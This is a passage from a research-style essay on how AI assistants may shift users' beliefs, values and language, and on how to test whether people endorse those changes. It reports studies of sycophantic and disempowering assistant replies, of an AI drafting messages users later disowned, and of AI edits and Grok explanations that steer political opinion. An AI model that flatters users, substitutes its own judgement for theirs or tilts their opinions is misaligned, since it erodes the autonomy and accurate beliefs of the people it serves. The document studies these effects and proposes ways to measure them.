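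Users asked for nearly all of this. Anthropic concludes that people gave up their judgement voluntarily and that Claude went along when it could have redirected them. But the method would be poor at detecting gentler influence, because it gives the best possible rating to an assistant that offers several perspectives and leaves the decision to the user. The models in the experiment by Rahman and colleagues did this, and people's priorities still shifted.

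### "It wasn't me"

In some conversations, users revealed what they had gone on to do. In about 1 in 2,100, someone seemed to have adopted a false belief with Claude's help, and in about 1 in 5,600, someone seemed to have acted against their own values. One group of about 50 users had sent messages that Claude had drafted or coached to romantic interests, former partners or family members. Many then came back with remarks such as "it wasn't me" and "I should have listened to my own intuition". (The remarks come from a summary written by a model, so they may not be the users' exact words.)

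Many of these messages had gone badly, and some had ended in rejection or blocking. People also regret messages they wrote themselves, so regret alone is weak evidence that the assistant led someone away from their values. The complaint "It wasn't me" is better evidence because it is about whose message it was, not how it was received.

Most people who had adopted false beliefs expressed no regret. The researchers found nobody in the December sample who had clearly taken on a value judgement that was not their own. They warn that it may still have happened, since they could detect it only if the user recognised the problem and mentioned it in the same conversation. A person whose values had shifted would be unlikely to do either.

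### What a thumbs up records

Claude's users can give a conversation a thumbs up or a thumbs down. Sharma and colleagues applied the same method to more than 500,000 rated conversations. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for each of the three risks received a higher share of thumbs up than average, and this held across topics. The ratings apply to whole conversations, and nobody knows how the same users would have rated a more restrained reply. Perhaps people who confide in an assistant about a break-up are grateful for any answer that is kind.

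Approval ratings fell well below average when users seemed to have already acted against their values, but stayed above average when users had adopted a false belief.

Low approval in these cases is partly built into their definition, because the rating model identified them largely by expressions of regret. Someone who sent Claude's message, got a warm reply and was delighted would not have been counted. The fall should therefore not simply be read as people correcting a hasty judgement after reflection, and the study can't show how often people regret following a script. Approval also fell for value judgements, but I would give that result little weight because the researchers had found no clear example against which to check the classification.

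Users' continued approval of false beliefs is more informative, because a company that relied on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings would be praised for mistakes its users hadn't noticed.

Sharma and colleagues offer two interpretations of the high ratings. Short-term feedback may be unreliable because people give it before they learn how the advice will harm them, which fits the experiments in which participants preferred a sycophantic chatbot. Alternatively, people may have a robust desire to defer, which the ratings accurately reflect.

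An example from the paper makes the second reading hard to dismiss. A user with a report due at five hasn't eaten by one o'clock and asks the assistant to just decide for them. One reply tells them to eat, take a ten-minute break and then work for 45 minutes. Another also tells them to eat, but adds that they know their situation best and asks what sounds more doable. The study classes the first reply as supporting disempowerment. Anthropic's *preference model*, which predicts raters' choices in human feedback training, scored the first reply 0.84 and the second −0.14. I think the preference model ranked them correctly. The user has decided to let someone else plan the next hour, and another question only gives them more to deal with. But deferring about lunch is very different from deferring about whether to end a marriage, and a thumbs up doesn't distinguish between the two.

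The researchers also tested whether a preference model would push training in the same direction as users' ratings. Claude wrote 32 answers to each of 360 invented prompts designed to draw out disempowering answers, and the researchers looked at which answers the preference model favoured. Choosing answers by its scores neither raised nor lowered the share of disempowering ones by much. Anthropic had trained the preference model to favour honesty and harmlessness as well as helpfulness, which may be why its scores did not simply match users' approval.

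### The rise during 2025

The share of rated conversations with moderate or severe potential rose between late 2024 and late 2025, most sharply around June, but stayed below 10 per cent. Personal topics became more common over the same period, but that can't fully explain the rise, because the rates also rose within those topics.

Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4 at about the time of the steepest rise. However, the increase took several months, and Anthropic says that sycophancy has declined from one generation of its models to the next. Users may have become more willing to confide in Claude, and they may have changed what they rate. Suppose 50 of every 1,000 ratings concern worrying conversations and 400 are complaints about failed tasks. If better models halve the complaints, the same 50 conversations rise from 5 to 6.25 per cent of ratings. The researchers can't separate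 these explanations, so the trend is more a reason to keep measuring than evidence that assistants were getting worse.

### Whose idea of authenticity

Sharma and colleagues base their study on the view that each person must discover their values for themselves. On this view, an assistant that substitutes its own judgement for the user's risks disempowering them, even when this is meant to help.

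Many people would disagree, because someone who believes that a wiser authority should answer moral questions does not feel diminished by consulting one. The researchers accept that deference can be harmless, as when children follow their parents' guidance, but they still rate systematic deference as severe potential. Their scale therefore favours self-direction over conformity and tradition.

The view also doesn't account well for people whose values change. Anthropic's example of distortion is someone who, while deciding whether to quit a job, starts to weigh titles and pay above creative fulfilment, a value they "actually hold". But people sometimes discover that money matters more to them than they had thought. Calling Marta's change a distortion would assume that her earlier values were her real ones, which is the point in dispute.

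### Words that spread from models to people

A conversation record ends when the user closes the window. What people say and write afterwards might show what they took away with them.

Writing is difficult to use as evidence of how AI changes people's own language, because a model may have produced it. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) cites an estimate that at least 13.5 per cent of biomedical abstracts from 2024 had been processed with a language model. If "delve" becomes more common in abstracts, scientists may only be pasting it from a model's output. Geng, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *The Impact of Large Language Models in Academia*, found that words such as "significant" had also become more frequent in talks at machine learning conferences, but speakers often read from prepared text, which a model may also have written.

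Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication*, studied podcasts, and have since enlarged their study to 737,083 hours of unscripted English conversation. They had GPT models edit texts written by people and noted which words the models tended to add. They matched each of these words with a group of words that the models neither favour nor avoid, and whose combined frequency had followed the same trend as the word's before ChatGPT's release in November 2022. They estimate ChatGPT's effect from any gap that opened between the word and its comparison group after the release.

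Between 13 and 18 months after ChatGPT's release, "delve" appeared in about 44 per cent more science and technology podcast episodes than the comparison predicted. The rise was only 9 per cent in a sample covering all subjects, and there was a slight fall in sports podcasts. Of the 36 words that the models favoured most, 28 became more common, 13 of them clearly. The effect disappeared when the researchers used a false, earlier release date for ChatGPT in the analysis.

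Use of "delve" then fell, and in the most recent months of data, up to April 2026, it was 35 per cent below its predicted level in the sample covering all subjects. By then the press had made the word notorious as a sign of AI writing, and newer GPT models had largely stopped using it, so we can't tell how much of the fall was deliberate avoidance. Use of "boast", "meticulous" and "showcase", which attracted less ridicule, remained elevated.

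In a smaller study, *Model Misalignment and Language Change*, Anderson, Galpin and Juzek (2025) tracked 20 words associated with AI through 22 million words from 17 podcasts. Fourteen became more common and six, including "crucial" and "realm", became less common. Their synonyms showed no overall trend. They leave open whether AI exposure or ordinary language change was responsible.

Yakura and colleagues also ran an experiment in which 496 people played a picture-guessing game with a chatbot. The chatbot used one of two words for the same thing, such as "mug" or "cup", chosen at random. After a three-minute break, participants described new pictures aloud with no chatbot present. They used the chatbot's word 58 per cent of the time and the alternative 23 per cent. Only 15 people had noticed anything about the chatbot's vocabulary. People pick up words from human partners to a similar degree,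 so this may be ordinary imitation. But a popular model talks to hundreds of millions of people, while a talkative friend influences a few dozen. The experiment took place in a single session, so it doesn't show how long people kept using the chatbot's words.

### From wording to thought

Research cited in *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* traces the models' overuse of words like "delve" to training on human feedback. If that is right, the preferences of a fairly small group of raters have influenced how podcast hosts speak. Saying "delve" instead of "explore" doesn't change anyone's values, so the case is interesting mainly because of this possible origin.

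Sourati, Ziabari and Dehghani (2025), in *The Homogenizing Effect of Large Language Models on Human Expression and Thought*, review evidence that language models are making people's writing and thinking more alike. They argue that models favour common phrasings because they are trained to predict the likeliest next words, that training on human feedback narrows the range further, and that people then pick up these phrasings and spread them through their own writing. They cite evidence that style has become less varied on Reddit and in scientific writing, and that AI-written college essays resemble those of affluent applicants. They also warn that models' step-by-step explanations may discourage more intuitive ways of reasoning.

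Measures of style can't establish that last claim. A student who writes that her parents' divorce "taught her resilience" may have accepted a suggestion without much thought, may have picked up the phrase earlier and now use it unprompted, or may really have come to see the divorce as a lesson. Her sentence is the same in each case. Studying unscripted speech largely rules out pasting, but it doesn't show whether people have changed their minds or only borrowed a phrase. The WildChat test of diversity had the same weakness.

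Some words carry judgements. If a woman learns from Claude to call her mother "toxic", she has learned a word that implies more than "difficult" does. *AI-Associated Lexical Shifts Across 34 Languages* (2026) found that the words models overuse in different languages are closer in meaning to each other than matched comparison words are, which suggests that models may spread some of the same ideas across languages, not only habits of English. To find out whether people who adopt such words also adopt the judgements, researchers would have to ask them questions such as how a daughter should treat a difficult mother.

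### When the assistant edits a political post

An assistant can also change what a text says without changing its author's mind. *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion* (Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who drafts a post saying that AI might be useful for personalising education. The "improved" version urges everyone to embrace AI and revolutionise education for every student. The user likes its energy and publishes it.

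The team asked nine models to draft or improve posts on 13 contested topics while preserving the original voice and meaning. Software then scored each text from 0 (against) to 1 (in favour). Even in rewrites that stayed on the author's side, the models shifted the text's opinion in consistent directions, for example towards gun control and against atheism. A model's stated opinion only moderately predicted the direction of its edits. The models expressed favourable views of atheism, for example, but their edits tended to shift posts against it.

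Part of this shift may come from more polite wording. One of the models, Google's Gemma 3, made posts in the Twitter collection more favourable to both Hillary Clinton and Donald Trump, and to every other topic except atheism. An editor asked to improve an angry tweet will probably soften it, which makes it more favourable to whoever it attacks. The scores do depend on political content, since the shift in favour of abortion weakened or reversed when the researchers gave the model a conservative outlook. But the researchers did not have human readers judge the posts or let authors decide whether to accept them.

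Tsirtsis and colleagues then modelled what happens when such edits pass through a network. At each step, a person's opinion is a mixture of their original view, with weight λ, and the average of the posts they read, with weight 1 − λ. The AI keeps a share *m* of each post's opinion and pulls the rest towards a position of its own. If everyone is equally stubborn and nobody has more influence than anyone else, then

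final shift in average opinion = shift from a single edit × (1 − λ) / (λ + (1 − λ)(1 − *m*)).

Suppose the average opinion is 0.5 and the AI moves every post a tenth of the way towards 0.7. A single edit shifts opinion by 0.02. With λ = 0.3, the final shift is 1.9 times as large, or about 0.04. With λ = 0.1, it is 4.7 times as large, or about 0.09. The effect grows because people read edited posts, adjust their views and write new posts, which the AI edits again. The average never passes 0.7, so the shift is limited. In simulations on a real Twitter network, the shift was up to 8.9 times the original bias.

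Those simulations assumed that 60 per cent of users had the AI edit everything they posted. Real use may be far lower. *Perceived Trust and Transparency in AI-Altered vs. Human-Written LinkedIn Posts* (2026) searched 544,445 ChatGPT conversations with enough English text and found 53 in which someone asked for changes to an existing social media post, about 1 in 10,000. That search would miss people who used a platform's own AI editing button, such as the one LinkedIn offered for more than two years before withdrawing it in 2026.

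People can also encounter this problem when they use an assistant to read. X has a button that asks its model, Grok, to explain a post. Tsirtsis and colleagues recreated it for 39 pro-choice and 39 pro-life posts, all from 2016, and had another model judge the 1,170 claims that Grok supplied as context. It judged that 35 per cent of the claims about pro-choice posts supported the author's side, compared with more than half for pro-life posts. The researchers removed X's instructions to Grok one at a time and traced the difference to an instruction about "challenging mainstream narratives". Without it, neither of their two measures showed statistically significant bias. They could find the cause only because X publishes these instructions. The button itself shows users three short factual claims, but not the instruction that helped select them.

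## Testing whether people endorse what they have become

The largest surveys about AI ask people about their hopes and fears. It is harder to ask people whether they approve of how AI has changed them, because few have a record of what they were like before.

### What people say they want

Anthropic's *What 81,000 people want from AI* reports on interviews the company ran with 80,508 people in 159 countries during one week in December 2025. Anthropic invited everyone with a Claude account, had a version of Claude ask the questions, and used Claude to sort the answers. The most common hope was to do better work (19 per cent), but 14 per cent most wanted AI to guide a personal transformation, such as emotional growth or a change of habits. When asked about their worries, 22 per cent mentioned losing autonomy and 16 per cent losing the ability to think for themselves.

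A few people did judge how they had changed. Someone in Hungary described learning emotional intelligence from AI and using it with people to become a better person. A student in Japan felt that Claude was drawing the line between the two of them, and added that even this remark "doesn't feel like my own opinion". A South Korean user who had confided in Claude instead of talking to a friend called that a "stupid choice", because they lost the friendship as a result. A test of endorsement needs this kind of testimony, but also evidence of what these people valued beforehand and how many others would agree with them. People who had given up on Claude in disgust were also unlikely to take part.

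To reach people who don't use AI, Anthropic (2026) had the polling company YouGov survey 51,993 Americans aged 16 and over in November and December 2025. Of these, 56 per cent were at least somewhat worried that AI would leave people unable to think for themselves. The figure was 46 per cent among people who used AI every day at work and 62 per cent among those who never did. Experience may have reassured the daily users, or worried people may have avoided AI. People may also stop worrying about dependence as they become dependent. About a third of the unworried expected significant disruption if AI disappeared tomorrow, compared with about a fifth of the worried. YouGov surveyed each person only once, so the results can't distinguish between these explanations.

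The third large source is PRISM, a dataset from late 2023 in which 1,500 English-speaking crowdworkers from 75 countries described how an AI model should behave and then rated models' answers. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale, 2026) analysed the descriptions and found that truthfulness was the most common request, at 49 per cent, while no other quality exceeded 23 per cent. People who wanted truthfulness disagreed about what it required, with some asking for expert consensus and others for unpopular views.

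In the same analysis, 18 per cent of people objected to AI influencing its users or being biased. This is the closest the three surveys come to recording a preference about being changed, but it combines two complaints. Someone who wants to make their own decisions is counted with someone who finds the models too left-wing. Two people who independently coded a sample of the answers also agreed only moderately on how to classify them.

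People's stated priorities are a poor guide to how they rate AI answers. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, compared the importance that 1,396 PRISM participants gave to qualities such as factuality with their ratings of 29,347 answers. People who prioritised a quality favoured models that other participants considered strong on it, but not answers that scored higher on the researchers' text-based measures of it, perhaps partly because those measures were crude. Features the survey had not asked about, such as length and formatting, were at least as strongly associated with ratings. Information about the individual improved predictions of their choices by at most 0.13 percentage points.

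In September 2025, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (*PRISM-X*, 2026) brought back 530 of the participants and showed them the descriptions they had written two years earlier of what they wanted from AI. The share of this group using language models daily had risen from 5 to 32 per cent, yet 92 per cent agreed that their old description still reflected their wishes. Seeing their own words may have encouraged them to agree, and 47 per cent made changes when given the chance, although these were mostly small. More importantly, the descriptions are about AI, so they would not necessarily show how the people themselves had changed. Marta could have become far more ambitious over those two years and still want an assistant that is accurate and polite.

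### Turning public opinion into principles

Developers can also ask the public to write the principles for a model. For *Collective Constitutional AI*, a project by Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024) asked 1,002 American adults to propose rules for a chatbot and vote on each other's proposals. The participants submitted 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes.

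The researchers selected statements for their support across groups of voters, not just their overall popularity. They sorted voters by voting pattern, which gave two groups, and scored each statement by multiplying the shares that agreed in each group. A statement with 95 per cent support in one group and 60 per cent in the other scores 0.95 × 0.60 = 0.57, while one with 86 per cent support in both scores 0.74. The cut-off was about 0.72, so only the second would have become a principle.

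*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) raises the objection that this is still a kind of majority rule. The multiplication protects a minority that is large and united enough to form its own group, but not a tenth of the population spread evenly across both groups, because a rule that everyone else supports would score 0.81 (0.9 × 0.9) and pass.

The team then trained one model on the public's principles and another on Anthropic's. The public's model showed less bias on nine social dimensions and did equally well on tests of language, mathematics, helpfulness and harmlessness. On contentious topics, it tended to reframe the question positively instead of refusing to answer. Huang and colleagues had no direct measure of how closely a model followed its principles, so the public's model may not have followed the ones participants voted for.

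Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024), in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, object that many of the statements from that exercise, such as "The AI should be fun", are not values. They had a chatbot interview 500 Americans about how a model should answer three divisive requests, including one for advice about abortion. The chatbot summarised what each person thought mattered in that situation on a "values card". One card was about helping the person asking to find someone with more life experience to talk to. Participants then compared pairs of cards and said which value was wiser in that situation. These judgements form a *moral graph*, in which the values that people most often consider wiser rank highest.

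About 89 per cent of participants felt well represented, and about as many considered the graph fair, even if their own value was not ranked highest. Values from women who had sought advice about abortion often ranked at the top, although nobody had labelled those women as experts. Klingefjord and colleagues left training a model on the graph to future work.

Calling one value wiser than another is closer to endorsement than voting for a rule. But participants also reported leaving with a clearer idea of what mattered to them, and a chatbot had put that idea into words. *AI Phenomenology for Understanding Human-AI Experiences Across Eras* (Yun, Taranova and colleagues, 2026) describes how this can go wrong. After people had talked to a chatbot for a month, the researchers compared the values it inferred with the participants' own answers to Schwartz's questionnaire. Five of 20 people preferred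 the AI's portrait. One of them realised that she had misread some of the questions, so the AI had corrected a real mistake. Others found its reasoning so persuasive that they immediately revised their view of themselves. Using a chatbot to measure people's values may therefore change those values.

### How often people change their answers anyway

People also give different answers at different times when nobody has tried to influence them. In *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025), funded by OpenAI and Duke University, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues measured how often this happens. Participants chose which of two hypothetical patients should receive a kidney. The patients differed in up to eight ways, such as number of children, years of life they would gain and past violent crimes. Each session had 60 choices. Six of these came up twice in every session, with the patients' positions and the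 order of the details shuffled so that people would not recognise them.

The analysis covers 404 people who completed at least three sessions over up to two weeks. On average, they departed from their usual choice 6 to 20 per cent of the time, depending on the case. They were most consistent when nearly everything favoured one patient.

These rates matter for before-and-after studies. Suppose everyone departs from their usual choice 20 per cent of the time, independently on each occasion. Two answers from the same person differ when exactly one of them is unusual, which happens 2 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 32 per cent of the time. At a rate of 6 per cent, they differ 11 per cent of the time. The true figures are probably somewhat lower, because some people are much steadier than others. If a researcher gave a hard case to 100 people before and after a month with an assistant, about 30 might change their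 answers even if the assistant had no effect.

Some of this instability is meaningful. Some participants relied increasingly on the feature they considered most important. Keswani and colleagues could not tell from the choices alone whether these participants were getting tired or working out what they cared about, so they conclude that researchers also need to collect people's reasons. Choices about strangers' kidneys may be less stable than a person's answers to a long values questionnaire, where averaging over many items cancels out some of the noise. But anyone who claims that a person's values have changed needs to know how much that person's answers normally vary.

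### Letting the final self judge

Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, propose making later approval a condition that AI systems must meet. They write τ for the whole path that a person and a system follow together, including the person's circumstances, beliefs and preferences at every step. The person's preferences at the end are θ_T. The system is acceptable only if

*D*(τ; θ_T) ≤ ε,

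where *D* is the person's dissatisfaction with the path, judged by their final preferences, and ε is the most dissatisfaction the designers will tolerate. *D* is high if the person now thinks that a readily available alternative would have been better.

This condition catches some harms that immediate ratings miss. A user who gives a thumbs up to a message Claude has drafted, sends it, and later says "it wasn't me" would count as dissatisfied. The condition is much weaker when the system has changed the person who judges. In the earlier example, Marta today rates a life centred on community at 5 and her present life at 9. Her dissatisfaction *D*, the number of points by which the best alternative beats her actual path, is therefore 0. By her values of two years ago, she would rate the two lives at 10 and 4, and *D* would be 6. With a tolerance of 1, the assistant passes by her current values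 but fails by her earlier ones.

Kanwal and Tran combine approval with a limit on how far a system may move a person's preferences from where they would have gone under some baseline, such as minimal intervention or, in education, a human tutor. They also require that the system not increase the factual errors behind those preferences. The limit on influence would catch a rapid conversion, but they leave its size to the designers.

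The formula for that limit also misses some influence because it compares *average* preferences. If an assistant is equally likely to make someone much more or much less ambitious, the two possibilities cancel out and the formula shows no influence. Researchers who use a similar measure should therefore check whether people's values have spread out, as well as whether the average has moved.

Kanwal and Tran acknowledge that the verdict depends on when the person gives it, and they mention that one could instead require approval over a longer period. That would help with Marta's case only if the period began before the assistant had influenced her.

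### What people choose when leaving pays

A person can dislike what a product does to them and still use it every day. Economists have therefore studied what people choose when they are offered money to stop using a product.

Before the 2018 American midterm elections, Hunt Allcott and co-authors paid a random group of Facebook users to deactivate their accounts for four weeks. As Kanwal and Tran note, this reduced news consumption and political polarisation and raised people's reported well-being. The users' behaviour afterwards is more relevant to endorsement. They used Facebook less than the comparison group did and demanded less money to give it up again, which suggests some had overestimated how much they would miss it. But a month away can also change habits and tastes, so their later choices may reflect those changes. The effect on polarisation may not be general, since a larger experiment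 before the 2020 election found effects close to zero.

The price someone puts on an account also depends on whether their friends keep theirs. Leonardo Bursztyn and co-authors tested this with American college students in a 2023 working paper, *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*. They asked how much the students would need to be paid to leave TikTok or Instagram for four weeks while other students stayed. They then asked how much the students would value having the others leave as well. Some of the choices had real consequences, which gave the students a reason to answer honestly.

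| Average valuation | TikTok | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| Users would need to be paid to leave alone | $59 | $47 |
| Users would pay for everyone to leave, themselves included | $28 | $10 |
| Students without an account would pay for others to leave | $67 | $39 |

The first row alone would suggest that users get a lot out of these platforms. The second suggests that, on average, they would prefer a campus without the platforms, and that much of the platforms' value to them lies in not being left out. Assistants could create a similar trap. A student might refuse to give up an assistant while classmates keep theirs, yet prefer that nobody in the class had one. So continued use and subscription figures are weak evidence that people approve of what a system does to them. The experiment doesn't show that the platforms changed anyone's values, though, because a student may want TikTok gone just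 to get more sleep.

Asking people what they would pay for a model immediately after a conversation has the same weakness as asking them for a rating. In PRISM-X, participants answering a hypothetical question said they would pay 43 cents a week more for a model tuned to their own past ratings than for the untuned version. Tuning on people's ratings had made answers longer and more specific, but also more sycophantic, and participants rated more sycophantic models higher.

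### A study that could give an answer

A convincing study would have to begin before people start using the assistant. Participants would complete Schwartz's questionnaire twice, a few weeks apart, to show how much each person's answers normally vary. They would also say how they would feel about specific changes, such as caring more about achievement and less about old friends, and which methods of changing them they would accept. Franklin and colleagues call such wishes preference-change preferences. People seem to have views about methods. When Kirk and colleagues asked participants how acceptable they found six ways of personalising an AI model, methods that use information or ratings people deliberately give scored 74 out of 100 on average, while those that infer things from sources such as chat histories or facial expressions scored 53.

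Next, the researchers would decide at random who gets the assistant, so that they could separate its effects from those of age, a new job or the news. The trial should last many months, because the shift that Rahman and colleagues measured had largely faded within minutes, and the British trial of personal advice ended after two or three weeks.

Everyone would then spend a month without the assistant, as in the Facebook experiment. A change of emphasis that depends on daily conversations should fade in that time. If it remains, the person may have changed, or the change may persist because they have acted on it, for instance by taking a job in another city.

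Finally, participants would judge the change. The researchers could show each person their earlier and later value profiles without saying which is which, and ask which they would rather live by. Yun and colleagues similarly had people rate AI-written personas without labels. The researchers would then reveal the dates and ask whether the person is glad of the change and of how it happened. They would already have a record of the person's earlier judgment.

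| Earlier self | Later self | What it suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Would welcome the change | Approves | The best evidence of endorsement |
| Would object | Approves | Learning or successful manipulation; the researchers must examine how the change happened |
| Would welcome the change | Objects | The person got what they wanted and regrets it |
| Would object | Objects | The clearest sign of harm |

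Marta belongs in the second row, and a record of her conversations with the assistant might help show whether she learned something or was manipulated.

The people without the assistant need to answer the same questions, because their values will also have changed during the year. Approval from 70 per cent of users would be less reassuring if 80 per cent of non-users also approved of how they had changed. The study should also follow partners, friends and colleagues who never used the assistant. In Bursztyn's experiment, students without accounts would have paid the most for others to leave. A study of assistant users alone would miss the 19 singers who stayed in Marta's choir.

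### How many people it would take

The shifts in political opinion on X were around 0.1 standard deviations. A shift of that size would move an average person from the 50th to the 54th percentile, which nobody would notice in a friend. Suppose researchers want an 80 per cent chance of detecting it, with a 5 per cent risk of a false alarm if the assistant has no effect. The standard formula for two equal groups is

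people per group = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / 0.1² = 1,568.

The figure 1.96 comes from the accepted risk of a false alarm, and 0.84 from the desired chance of success. The study therefore needs 3,136 people at the end. Several practical matters change this number:

- **Baseline measurements.** If people's earlier scores have a correlation of 0.7 with their later ones, adjusting for them removes about half of the variation, and 800 people per group are enough.
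- **Dropping out.** Kirk and colleagues brought back 530 of 1,500 people after two years. At that rate, 3,136 people at the end means about 8,900 at the start. Those who leave may also be the ones the assistant has affected most.
- **Breaking the rules.** If half of the group without the assistant secretly uses one, the difference between the groups shrinks to 0.05. Halving the effect quadruples the sample, to 6,272 per group.
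- **Effects on other people.** To measure these, researchers could assign whole workplaces instead of individuals. Colleagues tend to resemble each other, so each additional one provides less new information. With 20 people per workplace and a correlation of 0.05 between colleagues, the study needs 1 + 19 × 0.05 = 1.95 times as many participants.

A technology company could afford a trial of this size, and Hackenburg and colleagues recruited nearly 77,000 people for their experiments on political persuasion. Keeping participants for a year and persuading half of them to go without an assistant when their colleagues have one are harder than recruiting them.

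### When almost everyone uses AI

Among the people who returned for PRISM-X, the share who had never used a language model fell from 19.4 per cent in 2023 to 2.1 per cent in 2025. At the 2025 rate, researchers would have to contact about 75,000 people to find 1,568 who had never used one. Those people would also be unusual in ways that matter, because some would have avoided AI on principle.

Asking current users to stop would not replace the missing group, because a system's effects may last after it is taken away, as the experiment with X's algorithm suggests.

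People who have never used an AI assistant still live among people who do. They read colleagues' AI-drafted emails, hear podcast hosts who have picked up its vocabulary, and take advice from friends who have consulted it. Suppose assistants shift their users' values by 0.3 standard deviations over ten years, and non-users shift by 0.2 because of the people around them. A perfectly run experiment comparing the two groups would measure an effect of 0.1. If non-users shifted by the full 0.3, the experiment would show no effect.

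Researchers can avoid the need for non-users by comparing one version of an assistant with another. A company could, for example, delay a new memory feature for a random half of the users who agree to take part. Such trials can show which version changes people more and which of those changes people are glad of. The trials cannot measure effects that all the versions share, so researchers who want to measure those effects need records of people's values from before they started using the assistant.
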